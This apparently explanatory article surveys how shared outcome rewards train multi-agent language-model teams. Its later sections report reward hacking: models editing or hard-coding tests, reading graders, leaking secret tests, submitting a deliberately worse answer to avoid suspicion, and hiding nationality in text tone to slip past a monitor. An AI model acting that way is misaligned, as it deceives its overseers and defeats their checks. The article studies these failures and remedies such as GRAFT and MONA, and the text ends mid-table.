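These experiments trained one model at a time, and nearly all used questions with short answers. If three agents share a base model, a vote among them resembles a vote among three attempts by one model, although their role prompts may lead them to different answers. Extra agents can reduce errors from unlucky samples without correcting a mistake that the base model usually makes. If the agents read one another's answers before voting, their votes are even less independent.

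Teams may also make more errors that don't cancel. A team uses the same role prompts and message formats on every question, so training could reinforce a habit that affects every answer. For example, the checker in the median team could learn to repeat the coder's answer, which would raise agreement whether or not the answer was right. Similarly, when Xue and colleagues rewarded critics for agreeing, the agents learned to approve every solution. Wilson and colleagues' measurements don't rule out this risk in teams, because their model worked alone.

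Agents with different base models did better in Xue and colleagues' experiments, and such agents can also vote together. In RLCCF, a method that He and colleagues describe, several models answer each question repeatedly, and a model gets more weight when its own answers agree with one another. This helps if consistent models are usually right, but if one model makes the same mistake every time, its wrong answer gets the greatest weight.

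Other methods add information from outside the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to check answers before the system settles on a consensus, so a popular wrong answer can lose. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that most reward errors in majority-vote training came from rewarding wrong answers rather than failing to reward right ones. The researchers used a limited set of questions with known answers to train a separate model to correct the rewards, concentrating on cases where the majority was wrong or a minority was right. They then froze this model and used it on questions without known answers. The method improved on plain majority voting in every configuration they tested.

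## What does one team reward tell each agent?

An answer key or a test suite can score a team's final result, so the agents don't need to vote on whether they were right. The simplest way to train the team is to give every agent that same score. If the median team's program passes its tests, the planner, coder and checker all receive 1, and if it fails, they all receive 0. The designer doesn't have to write a separate reward for each role, but each agent learns from a score that also depends on what its teammates did.

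### How MAGRPO trains a team

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended GRPO to teams and called the result MAGRPO. Training repeats these steps:

1. The system picks a task and gives each agent its own prompt.
2. Every agent writes a group of responses, say four. The first response from each agent forms the first joint attempt, the second response from each forms the second, and so on.
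3. A reward function gives each joint attempt one score.
4. If the task has another turn, each agent receives feedback and writes again.
5. For each turn, the system adds up an attempt's scores from that turn to the last. It then subtracts the group's average to get the advantage.
6. The system updates every agent's weights using the same advantage.

Suppose four joint attempts score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The average is 0.5, so the advantages (score minus average) are +0.4, 0, −0.1 and −0.3. Training then makes every agent's response in the first attempt more probable, even if one of those responses was useless. This is an outcome-only reward when each attempt has one turn. If there are several turns, the team gets a score after each turn, but the agents still share it.

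The alternative in older multi-agent research is a central critic, a network that estimates the team's expected reward from all the agents' information. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes such critics as resource-intensive and unstable at the scale of language models. Sharing one score among the agents is still common. For example, *DecArena* (2026), a benchmark for large decentralised teams, includes a training method that runs the whole team eight times on each task and applies each run's relative score to every decision in that run.

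Liu and colleagues tested MAGRPO on pairs of coding agents with 3 billion weights each. One agent writes a helper function and the other writes the main function, without seeing each other's work. The reward combines scores for structure, valid syntax and the share of tests passed, with a bonus if the main function uses the helper properly. The table gives the share of tests passed on HumanEval and on CoopHumanEval, a set the researchers built from problems that divide naturally into two functions.

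| System | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| One untrained model (7 billion weights) | 64.8% | 63.4% |
| The same model after training | 65.6% | 66.7% |
| Two untrained agents working in parallel | 42.5% | 40.1% |
| Two agents trained with MAGRPO, one turn | 61.6% | 71.2% |
| Two agents trained with MAGRPO, several turns | 68.4% | 75.0% |

Liu and colleagues found no significant improvement over the single model on HumanEval. Some HumanEval problems, such as returning the length of a string, don't need a second function, and they encouraged main functions that merely wrapped the helper. The multi-turn agents also received error reports from tools, so the shared reward may not explain all of their advantage.

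The pairs learned to divide the work without a separate reward for each role. Sometimes the helper function solved most of the problem and the main function added a backup. In other cases, the main agent split the problem and left part of it to the helper.

In another experiment, two smaller models wrote a short and a detailed summary of the same Reddit post. Training raised their combined score to 94.5% of the maximum, compared with 23.2% for an untrained pair. The score measured length, shared vocabulary and the use of transition words but not accuracy, so the result is better evidence that the models coordinated than that they wrote good summaries.

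### A partly shared reward in MAPoRL

*MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) trained agents that answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. A separate model, trained to estimate whether an answer is correct, scores every answer. An agent's reward combines the score of its current answer with the average score of all the agents' later answers.

Suppose two agents have two turns, and both turns count equally. One agent's first answer scores 0.3, and the two agents' revised answers score 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.7. The reward for that first answer is (0.3 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.5, so a poor answer can still be rewarded if it leads to better ones. In the last turn, each agent receives only its own score. The agents' rewards are therefore partly shared.

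Park and colleagues trained a model with 3.4 billion weights on logical inference questions, then tested three copies of it on school mathematics. Their accuracy rose from 67.7% before discussion to 72.0% after two rounds of revision, while that of three untrained copies fell from 67.7% to 64.0%. In a separate test without discussion, trained models did about as well as the original, so the training probably taught them to use one another's answers rather than to do mathematics better. The benefit may depend on the model, since this training method, MAPoRL, barely improved debate in a later comparison by Xue and colleagues.

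Park and colleagues also used a simple game to show why the agents should train together. In each of two turns, an agent either collaborates or works independently. Collaborating pays R_col at first, working independently pays R_ind, which is higher, and successful collaboration pays R_syn later. If the partner collaborates with probability π, the agent should collaborate when

(R_syn − R_ind) × π ≥ R_ind − R_col

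With payoffs of 1, 0.6 and 0.4 for R_syn, R_ind and R_col, collaborating is worthwhile for an agent only if its partner also collaborates at least half the time. An agent that trains beside a fixed, uncooperative partner will therefore learn to work alone. If both agents train, each can become a better partner for the other.

### How the signal weakens as a team grows

Suppose every agent is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, and the team succeeds only if all of them are right. A team of three succeeds with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. An agent can be right in a failed run because a teammate was wrong, and the probability of this is

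(0.8 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512) = 0.59

The next table compares teams of three and ten. The advantages are the reward minus its average, without division by the standard deviation.

| | Three agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the team succeeds | 51% | 11% |
| Chance that an agent was right, given that the team failed | 59% | 78% |
| Correlation between an agent's correctness and the reward | 0.51 | 0.17 |
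| Average advantage when the agent is right | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Average advantage when the agent is wrong | −0.51 | −0.11 |

In a typical failed run by the team of ten, about eight agents were right, but training still makes their outputs less probable. Over many runs, right outputs have a positive average advantage and wrong outputs a negative one, but the signal is noisier in the larger team. The number of runs needed to detect a weak correlation is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the square of the correlation, so an agent in the team of ten needs about nine times as many runs as an agent in the team of three.

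Long runs create the same problem even for a single agent. Zhang's survey of credit assignment cites software agents that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If one wrong tool call on the third turn ruins the run, dozens of correct actions afterwards receive the same penalty as the mistake. Methods that estimate each agent's contribution, such as the one by Li and colleagues, are meant to reduce this noise.

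### When every attempt fails

When all the attempts in a group fail or all succeed, every advantage is zero and GRPO gets no training signal from that group. Large teams produce such groups more often. In the example, they make up 0.8% of groups of eight attempts for the team of three, but 40% for the team of ten, and nearly all of the larger team's are failures. Eight failed runs by ten agents contain 80 outputs, of which about 62 are right, but training reinforces none of them.

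Partial scores can help distinguish between failed attempts. Liu and colleagues' coding reward, for example, gives some credit for a valid program that fails its tests.

### Lazy agents in ReMA

An agent that contributes almost nothing still receives the full reward when its teammates succeed. Researchers call it a lazy agent. According to Zhang's survey of orchestration, MAGRPO doesn't directly address this free-riding.

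*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied the problem in ReMA, a system of two agents that take turns on mathematics problems. A meta-thinking agent plans and monitors the work, and a reasoning agent carries out the steps. Both agents use the same weights with different prompts. ReMA gives every turn in a run the same advantage, which depends only on the final answer.

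To measure how much one agent's message affected the next, the researchers blocked the model's attention to that message and calculated the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without it. A small divergence means the next message would have been much the same without it. As ReMA trained, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the meta-thinking agent's grew. The reasoning agent often copied or summarised the other agent's work, and sometimes wrote nothing. A large influence does not mean that a message helped, because a misleading message can also change what comes next.

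A shared reward allows this behaviour, but Zhang and colleagues trace it to ReMA's training formula, which divides each run's update by its number of turns so that long runs don't dominate. Suppose one successful run has two turns and another has four, both with an advantage of +1. Each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the short run but only 1/4 in the long one, so training reinforces the actions that led to the short run more strongly. Early in training, runs with a lazy agent tended to have fewer turns, so this weighting favoured them.

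The paper adds that short runs are also favored when both runs fail, because they receive a smaller penalty, but that doesn't follow from its formula. With an advantage of −1, each turn in the short run gets −1/2 and each turn in the long run gets −1/4, so the short run has the larger penalty per turn. The explanation works for successful runs, but the overall effect depends on how often the team succeeds.

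The remedy, called Dr. MAMR, has three parts:

- It removes the division by T.
- It estimates each message's influence during training by hiding the message and measuring how the probability of the next one changes. It averages the results over similar messages in different runs.
- It lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and restart. A restart earns +1 if hiding the earlier work makes a correct final answer more probable or a wrong one less probable, and −1 if it does the opposite.

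Dr. MAMR adds the influence and restart scores, each with its own weight, to the advantage from the final answer, so it uses intermediate rewards as well as the outcome. The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems.

| System | 7 billion weights | 14 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| One agent trained with GRPO | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Two agents without training | 50.2% | 55.4% |
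| ReMA | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Dr. MAMR | 58.4% | 62.5% |

On average, ReMA did better than the untrained team, so a lazy agent didn't prevent all learning. But ReMA did worse than a single agent, and with the smaller model its training reward fell to zero after 150 steps, while Dr. MAMR remained stable.

Zhang and colleagues also removed one part of the remedy at a time. On a set of olympiad problems, the full method with the smaller model scored 52.3%. The score fell to 47.9% when they put the division by T back, 45.3% when they removed the influence score, and 50.6% when they removed restarts. Correcting the formula helped, but didn't produce the full gain on its own.

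### One baseline for agents with different jobs

*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem that a shared reward can cause. In its search team, a verifier agent decides whether the team needs more evidence and, if so, calls a search agent. An answer agent eventually writes the response. The search agent is active only in some runs, but ordinary GRPO compares its rewards with the average across all runs.

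Suppose the team attempts a question eight times. The four runs without a search all succeed, and one of the four runs with a search succeeds. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. The search agent's outputs therefore receive an advantage of +0.77 in the successful run and −1.29 in each of the other three, an average of −0.77. But the search agent controls only the quality of its queries, not whether a search happens, so it is fairer to compare each of its runs with the others in which it acted.

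Feng and colleagues proved that the average squared size of agent k's update depends mainly on the factor

(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward over all runs. μₖ and σₖ are the same quantities for the steps at which agent k acts. In the example, the factor is (0.1875 + 0.1406) / 0.2344 = 1.4. It can become much larger when an agent acts mostly in unusually good or bad runs, and a few huge updates can then disrupt training. If an agent acts once in every run, its mean and standard deviation match the team's, so the factor is 1. The problem therefore comes from uneven participation, and a pipeline in which every agent acts once per run avoids it.

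Dr. MAS uses each agent's own mean and standard deviation:

A = (R − μₖ) / σₖ

The successful search in the example now gets +1.73 and the three failures get −0.58 each, so the four values average to zero. Every agent still gets the same reward R.

| Task and model size | Weights | One agent | Team with ordinary GRPO | Team with Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 billion | Shared | 55.9% | 56.8% | 59.0% |
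| Mathematics, 4 billion | Separate | 55.9% | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Mathematics, 8 billion | Shared | 56.6% | 57.8% | 62.3% |
| Mathematics, 8 billion | Separate | 56.6% | 58.1% | 60.7% |
| Search, 3 billion | Shared | 32.5% | 34.8% | 36.7% |
| Search, 3 billion | Separate | 32.5% | 34.5% | 36.9% |
| Search, 7 billion | Shared | 42.1% | 41.5% | 42.5% |
| Search, 7 billion | Separate | 42.1% | 28.0% | 43.8% |

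In the last row, ordinary GRPO taught the team to stop calling the search agent. This failure accounts for much of the paper's headline 15.2% relative improvement on search, which falls to about 4.8% without that row. The gains in mathematics are more even and average 5.6%.

### Can a total score replace step scores?

A final score may contain more information than GRPO uses. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) showed that, under certain conditions, a learner can estimate the value of individual steps from total scores alone.

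Suppose a run's score is the sum of one score for the plan and one for the code. Plan A with program X scores 0.8, plan A with program Y scores 0.5, and plan B with program X scores 0.6. Replacing X with Y costs 0.3, so plan B with program Y should score 0.3, even though nobody has tried that combination. Jia and colleagues do this on a larger scale. They choose the step-reward function r̂ whose totals best fit the observed scores, by minimising the sum of

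(r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R)²

over all the runs. Here sₕ and aₕ are the state and action at step h, H is the number of steps and R is the run's total score. The learner can then use r̂ as if someone had supplied a reward for every step.

Their main theorem limits the error in the estimated value of any policy π. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≤ c × H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|ℛ| / δ) / N)

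J(π) is the policy's true expected reward, and J_r̂(π) is its expected reward under r̂. N is the number of runs, |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions and c is a constant. C measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often π visits them to how often the policy that collected the data did.

Most importantly, Jia and colleagues proved that it is enough for the data to cover the separate steps rather than complete runs. Suppose a task has ten steps with two options at each, the state is just the step number, and the data come from coin flips. A policy that always picks a particular option at each step does so twice as often as the data, so C is 2. But each run in the data has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the policy's complete run, so a simpler analysis that required coverage of complete runs would need a ratio of 1,024.

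Learning from total scores can still require much more data as runs get longer. To keep the bound the same, the number of examples, N, must grow with the cube of the number of steps, H, so a run with four times as many steps may need 64 times as many examples. Jia and colleagues allow for this increase when they say that learning from total scores is no harder "up to polynomial factors".

### Do agent teams meet the conditions?

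| Condition | Does a team meet it? |
|---|---|
| One fixed policy produced all the runs independently | A batch of recorded runs can meet it, but the policies change after each update |
| The state contains everything relevant to what happens next | A central trainer may record enough, but each agent sees only part of it |
| The total score is the sum of scores for the steps | A pass-or-fail score often isn't a sum of separate contributions |
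| The true reward function is among the candidates | The designer usually can't check this |
| The data cover the states and actions of the new policy | This is hard because long message histories rarely repeat |

The third condition fails in a simple version of the median team. Suppose the team scores 1 if both the plan and the code are right, and 0 otherwise. Starting from two right parts, making either one wrong lowers the score by 1. If these effects added up, the score would be −1 when both are wrong, but it is 0.

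One way to restore the sum is to include the whole message history in the state. The last step can then receive the entire score, and every earlier step gets 0. But the last state and action then describe the complete run, so covering every step means covering every run. In the ten-step example, C could rise from 2 to 1,024, so the theorem would still hold but its guarantee would be weak.

A compact state that records only the relevant facts about a plan could spare the trainer from covering every possible wording. If the only relevant fact is whether the plan is sound, the trainer needs to cover just two kinds of plan, sound and unsound. Few real tasks come with such a summary, and finding one may be as difficult as judging the plans.

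Even if a team meets all the conditions, the theorem covers only a learner that estimates step rewards, whereas MAGRPO and ordinary GRPO copy the total to every agent or step. Jia and colleagues suggest that any practical advantage of step rewards probably comes from limitations of the algorithms rather than a lack of information in the outcomes. The theorem therefore supports the use of outcome data more strongly than it supports current ways of using it.

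Later theory limits this defence. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that, for learners that collect new runs as they improve, outcome rewards are almost as informative as step rewards when a form of coverage holds, but need exponentially more runs in another class of problems. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studies noisy totals in a problem where the observed score is either 0 or H, the number of steps. One better choice raises the expected score by a fixed amount, Δ, while the standard deviation of the score is about H/2. Detecting this difference therefore takes about a hundred times as many runs when there are ten times as many steps.

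Outcome rewards have worked well for some single models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which learned to write long chains of reasoning from rewards for correct answers. A model that works alone has all of its own text as context, and its reward doesn't have to be divided among agents that each have only part of the context.

### When do teams learn faster than single agents?

Su and Wu prove that teams can learn from fewer examples when subtasks are independent, because the number of examples needed then depends mainly on the hardest subtask. When later subtasks depend on earlier ones, the difficulties add up. If three subtasks needed 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples on their own, the team would need roughly 5,000 if the subtasks were independent and 8,000 if they were dependent, ignoring constants.

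The proof assumes separate rewards for each agent, which a single pass-or-fail score doesn't supply. The median team's subtasks are also dependent, because the coder needs the planner's work. So the theory supports using teams for work that splits into independent subtasks, but it doesn't show that teams will learn quickly from one shared score.

*Stronger Together* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the most impressive results for trained teams. On many-step planning tasks, single agents trained with GRPO solved 14% to 47% of the problems, while trained teams solved 96% to 99.5%. Trained teams also outperformed trained single agents by an average of 3.9 to 7.6 percentage points in coding and 9.0 to 17.9 in mathematics.

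AT-GRPO gives each agent a team reward plus a reward for its own job at each turn, instead of relying on a single final score. In coding, the team reward is the share of trusted tests that the program passes. The tester's own reward is the share of its tests that a known correct program passes. If the team's program passes half of the trusted tests and the correct program passes 90% of the tester's tests, the tester receives 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. A test that rejects the correct program lowers the tester's reward even when the coder does well.

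AT-GRPO also has each agent write four responses to the same prompt, compares those four and continues the run from the one with the highest reward. After the first turn, each run has a different history, so revisions from two runs may be responding to different programs. Comparing them can reward an agent for having a better starting point, which is a problem for MAGRPO when it has several turns.

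Several things changed at once, so the results don't show how much each contributed. In coding and mathematics, the single agents had one turn while the teams had up to four. The coding teams could also run tests and revise their programs. The results are good evidence for training teams with frequent feedback, but they provide little evidence about what a team can learn from its final result alone.

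### An uninformative target

When a shared reward comes from a fixed check, the rule for computing the team's score doesn't change as the agents improve. In the example with ten agents, the score is highest when every agent is always right. Zhou and colleagues' criticism that the target is "poorly defined" therefore doesn't fit this kind of reward very well. The check may still measure the wrong thing, but that would also be true if a single agent did all the work.

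The search experiment also suggests that the target is defined but uninformative. Feng and colleagues raised accuracy from 28.0% to 43.8% by changing only the baseline and keeping the team's goal the same. The original reward therefore contained useful information that ordinary GRPO did not use.

If the planner can solve a problem alone, a shared reward for accuracy gives a team with a silent coder the same score as a team in which both agents work. If the designer wants the coder to provide an independent check, the reward has to include that goal.

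A team reward can clearly define the best policy and still make training impractical if the team almost never receives a score that helps it improve. For example, if ten agents must all be right and each is independently right half the time, the team succeeds once in 1,024 runs on average, and about 99% of groups of eight attempts contain no success.

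## Does passing the final check mean the task was done as intended?

If only the final result is rewarded, a team that passes the final check gets the same reward however it got there. Three runs of the team writing a program to find medians could each score 1. In the first, the coder writes a program that finds medians. In the second, the planner gives a wrong reason for a plan that happens to work. In the third, the coder edits the test file so that every test reports a pass. Training reinforces what the agents did in all three runs.

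Rewarding only the final answer still tends to discourage guessing over time. If a model reasons correctly through a four-option question in 40% of attempts and guesses in the rest, it gets 55% right, and 27% of its right answers are guesses. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of +0.45 and each wrong one −0.55. A lucky guess therefore gets as much reinforcement as sound reasoning, but wrong guesses bring the average advantage of guessing down to −0.30. A shortcut that worked on every attempt would get the same reward as sound reasoning, so the reward would not lead training to remove it.

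### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of outcome and step feedback on a language task in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. For outcome feedback, the model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the researchers trained it over several rounds on those with the correct final answer. For step feedback, they trained it to imitate complete solutions written by people.

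At test time, each model generated 96 solutions per problem. The researchers picked one either by majority vote or with a reward model trained on final answers or on human labels for each step. Annotators then looked for wrong steps in 200 solutions per model, all with the correct final answer.

| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
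| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written steps | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written steps | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two methods produced nearly the same number of right answers, but outcome training reached more of them through faulty reasoning. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly answered 12 after writing that "there are 2 days in a day". Annotators often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. The 19.8% is an average, and it would be 7.9% if both annotators had to find a mistake and 31.7% if only one did, so the direction of the difference is more certain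 than its size.

Outcome labels still helped to teach sound reasoning. The reward model trained only on final answers agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, more often than with the final-answer labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect this is because recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. When they used this reward model's scores for the outcome training, the share of right answers with a wrong step fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They caution that mathematics may be a favourable case, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings.

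Experiments from 2026 found similar gaps. For example, the Llama models that Rahman and colleagues trained produced unsupported reasoning, and score gains in the early version of *SpecBench* didn't reflect real improvement. These studies measured different things from the 2022 one, so we can't tell from them whether the gap has grown or shrunk.

### Passing the test without doing the task

By 2026, cheating on tests was a familiar problem with the leading models. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, these models routinely hard-code test answers, train on the test set and play down problems. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites the developers' own reports on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 as evidence that recent models hack their rewards.

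Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, collected several specific cases:

- Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".
- METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.
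- Some versions of OpenAI's o3, saved partway through training, searched for the grading script and read it. On tasks designed to reveal an interest in the grader, they did this in up to a third of attempts.

The last rate is high partly because of the choice of tasks, and it doesn't estimate how often a model cheats in ordinary use. A model can also read a grading script without exploiting it. The Claude Mythos case is harder to catch with a final check because the model lowered its score to make the result look honest.

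A model's written reasoning may also fail to show whether the task was done as intended. Anthropic looked for signs of the grader in the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training. It found them in about 5% of sampled attempts, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. The 5% figure measures awareness of grading, which doesn't always lead to cheating. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, so the representation was contributing to the scores.

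An investigation, like a program, can pass the final check without being done as intended. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Claude model at Anthropic as an auditor that questions other models to uncover bad behaviour. They first tried a reward for how concerning the findings were, and then a reward of 0 or 1 on models in which they had planted a hidden behaviour. The auditor exploited both rewards, by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it hadn't established.

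### Teaching o3 that its grader and its developers disagree

A model can also pass a test honestly for the wrong reason. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could hard-code the test answers but decides against it because a grader would probably notice. Meinke calls this reward-seeking, which means working out what would earn a high reward and acting on it. Reward hacking is defined by what the model does, so a model can hack without seeking reward. For example, a well-known boat-racing program collected points by going in circles, although it had no concept of a reward.

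If the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a model that tries to do as the developers intend behave identically. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what models believed about the grader:

1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks. Some describe a grader that prefers one way of doing a task, and the others describe users or developers who prefer the opposite.
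2. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. Both copies do the same tasks, and the researchers compare how often each follows the grader.

For a behaviour f, such as using double quotes in Python, the measure is

gap = R(grader wants f, developers don't) − R(developers want f, grader doesn't)

where R is the share of attempts that show the behaviour. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents have to describe both parties, because a model that learns only that the grader likes double quotes may infer that users like them too. Stating the preferences in the prompt works less well, since models can recognise the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in one example and submitted code in the style the users preferred.

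To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favored the party it had been trained to please.

They then applied the method to versions of o3 from different stages of one training run, which targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions more often followed the grader's preferences on matters of style. Their choices between other parties, such as users and developers, changed relatively little.

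Another experiment gave the models a choice between keeping a promise of honesty and breaking it to complete a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when taught that the grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise when taught that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

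In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The later version had already broken the promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion changed little. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made the model keep its word most of the time. Its honesty depended heavily on what it believed would earn a reward, even when that went against the leadership's wishes.

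Training for reward hacking had a similar effect. The average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests.

These results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, and other models may develop differently. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and didn't find the effect. The difference could come from the models or from their training, and one failed replication isn't enough to tell which.

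### Does varied training favour reward-seeking?

Theory offers one reason why a model might come to seek reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to describe how selection changes a trait. Ignoring changes in the trait between parent and offspring, it says that

change in average trait = covariance of trait and success / average success

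For example, half of a model's answers might begin with a greeting, and those answers might succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time. The covariance between greeting and success is then 0.05, and the average success rate is 0.5. If training reproduced answers in proportion to their success, the share with a greeting would rise by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, from 50% to 60%, even if the greeting did nothing to help. The paper found this pattern in experiments on small models, where traits positively correlated with reward became more common and negatively correlated traits became rarer.

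In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research present Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

A simplified example shows why the variety of tasks could matter. Suppose training lasts 20 rounds, and each round doubles the weight of every strategy that earns a reward in it. The model has a separate habit for each kind of task, which works only on that kind. It also has a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards, which starts out 1,000 times rarer than each habit. With one kind of task, both the habit and the general strategy double 20 times, so the general strategy stays 1,000 times rarer. With ten kinds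 of task and two rounds of each, every habit doubles twice while the general strategy still doubles 20 times, so it ends up about 260 times as common as any one habit.

The example assumes that the general strategy works equally well everywhere and that practice on one task fully carries over to the others. A real model may also learn a different general strategy, such as trying to do what the user asked, and variety would favour that too if it earned as much reward. *Physics of RL*, an earlier blog post, likewise presents the link between variety and reward-seeking as a hypothesis. In its toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

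Apollo Research reports that experiments on several training pipelines support the framework. The o3 experiment followed one run over time, so it did not directly test the prediction about task variety. A direct test would train models on narrow and broad sets of tasks with the same amount of computing. The upward trend in the o3 run is compatible with the prediction, but longer training or greater awareness of being graded could also have caused it.

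### Penalising the cheating that a monitor can find

The most direct remedy is to watch the whole run and lower the reward when a monitor detects cheating. Hu and colleagues warn that this can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Their alternative, GRAFT, sends the weight updates from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which developers delete after training. In experiments on small models with simple monitors, deleting these parameters also removed some kinds of cheating the monitors couldn't detect.

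Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take a different approach, which doesn't require anyone to detect the cheating. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action a in state s to maximise

r(s, a) + the expected rewards from all later steps

whereas MONA maximises

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, made without using what happens later. An early action that secretly makes a later test easier therefore earns no extra reward unless the overseer mistakes it for a good idea.

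In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a Python problem and then wrote a program. Another language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both score 0.9, and the program then passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so it favours the trivial tests. MONA credits it with 0.9 either way. In the experiment, the model with ordinary training similarly learned to write correct but overly simple tests, some with the same expected output every time. Its measured reward was high, but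 its programs did badly on good tests that the researchers had withheld. The MONA model had a lower measured reward but did better on the withheld tests. Both models had received the same scores for the same steps, and differed only in whether the second score influenced the first step.

A team with a tester and a coder could have the same problem. AT-GRPO, the method from *Stronger Together*, partly avoids it by using trusted tests for the team's score, but the tester could still earn its own reward by writing trivial tests. The plan scores in *CoRe-Code* depend on later outcomes, and MONA doesn't allow rewards to depend on those.

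Farquhar and colleagues used simulated loan applications to show why this rule matters. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of a Welsh applicant with identical details. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged this. MONA prevented the hidden signals when the approval came from the monitor. They returned when the approval came from letting a frozen model finish the task and checking the result.

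MONA can lower performance. In the loan experiment, the model scored only about as well as it could without using nationality, which was intended but was lower than it could score by using it. On other tasks, MONA might discourage good strategies. The Go program AlphaGo once played a move that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer judging moves in advance would probably have discouraged it. MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that stores the expected answers. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because the risks from those systems were still limited, and recommended better monitoring first.

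### Where a better final check is enough

Another response is to improve the check. Uesato and colleagues suggest outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and step feedback otherwise. A proof checker comes close to being such a measure when someone other than the agents has stated the theorem. Because the task was to produce a valid proof, it doesn't matter whether the agents found it by insight or by luck, though they can still fail to explain the idea behind it.

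Well-built tests can do nearly as much for small programs. A designer could run the median program on thousands of random lists and compare the results with a trusted program's, so a program that only stored ten answers would fail. The tests also have to run somewhere the agents can't edit, and they should reveal little between submissions, as the GPT-5.6 Sol case shows.

| Task | Final check | What could still pass |
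|---|---|---|
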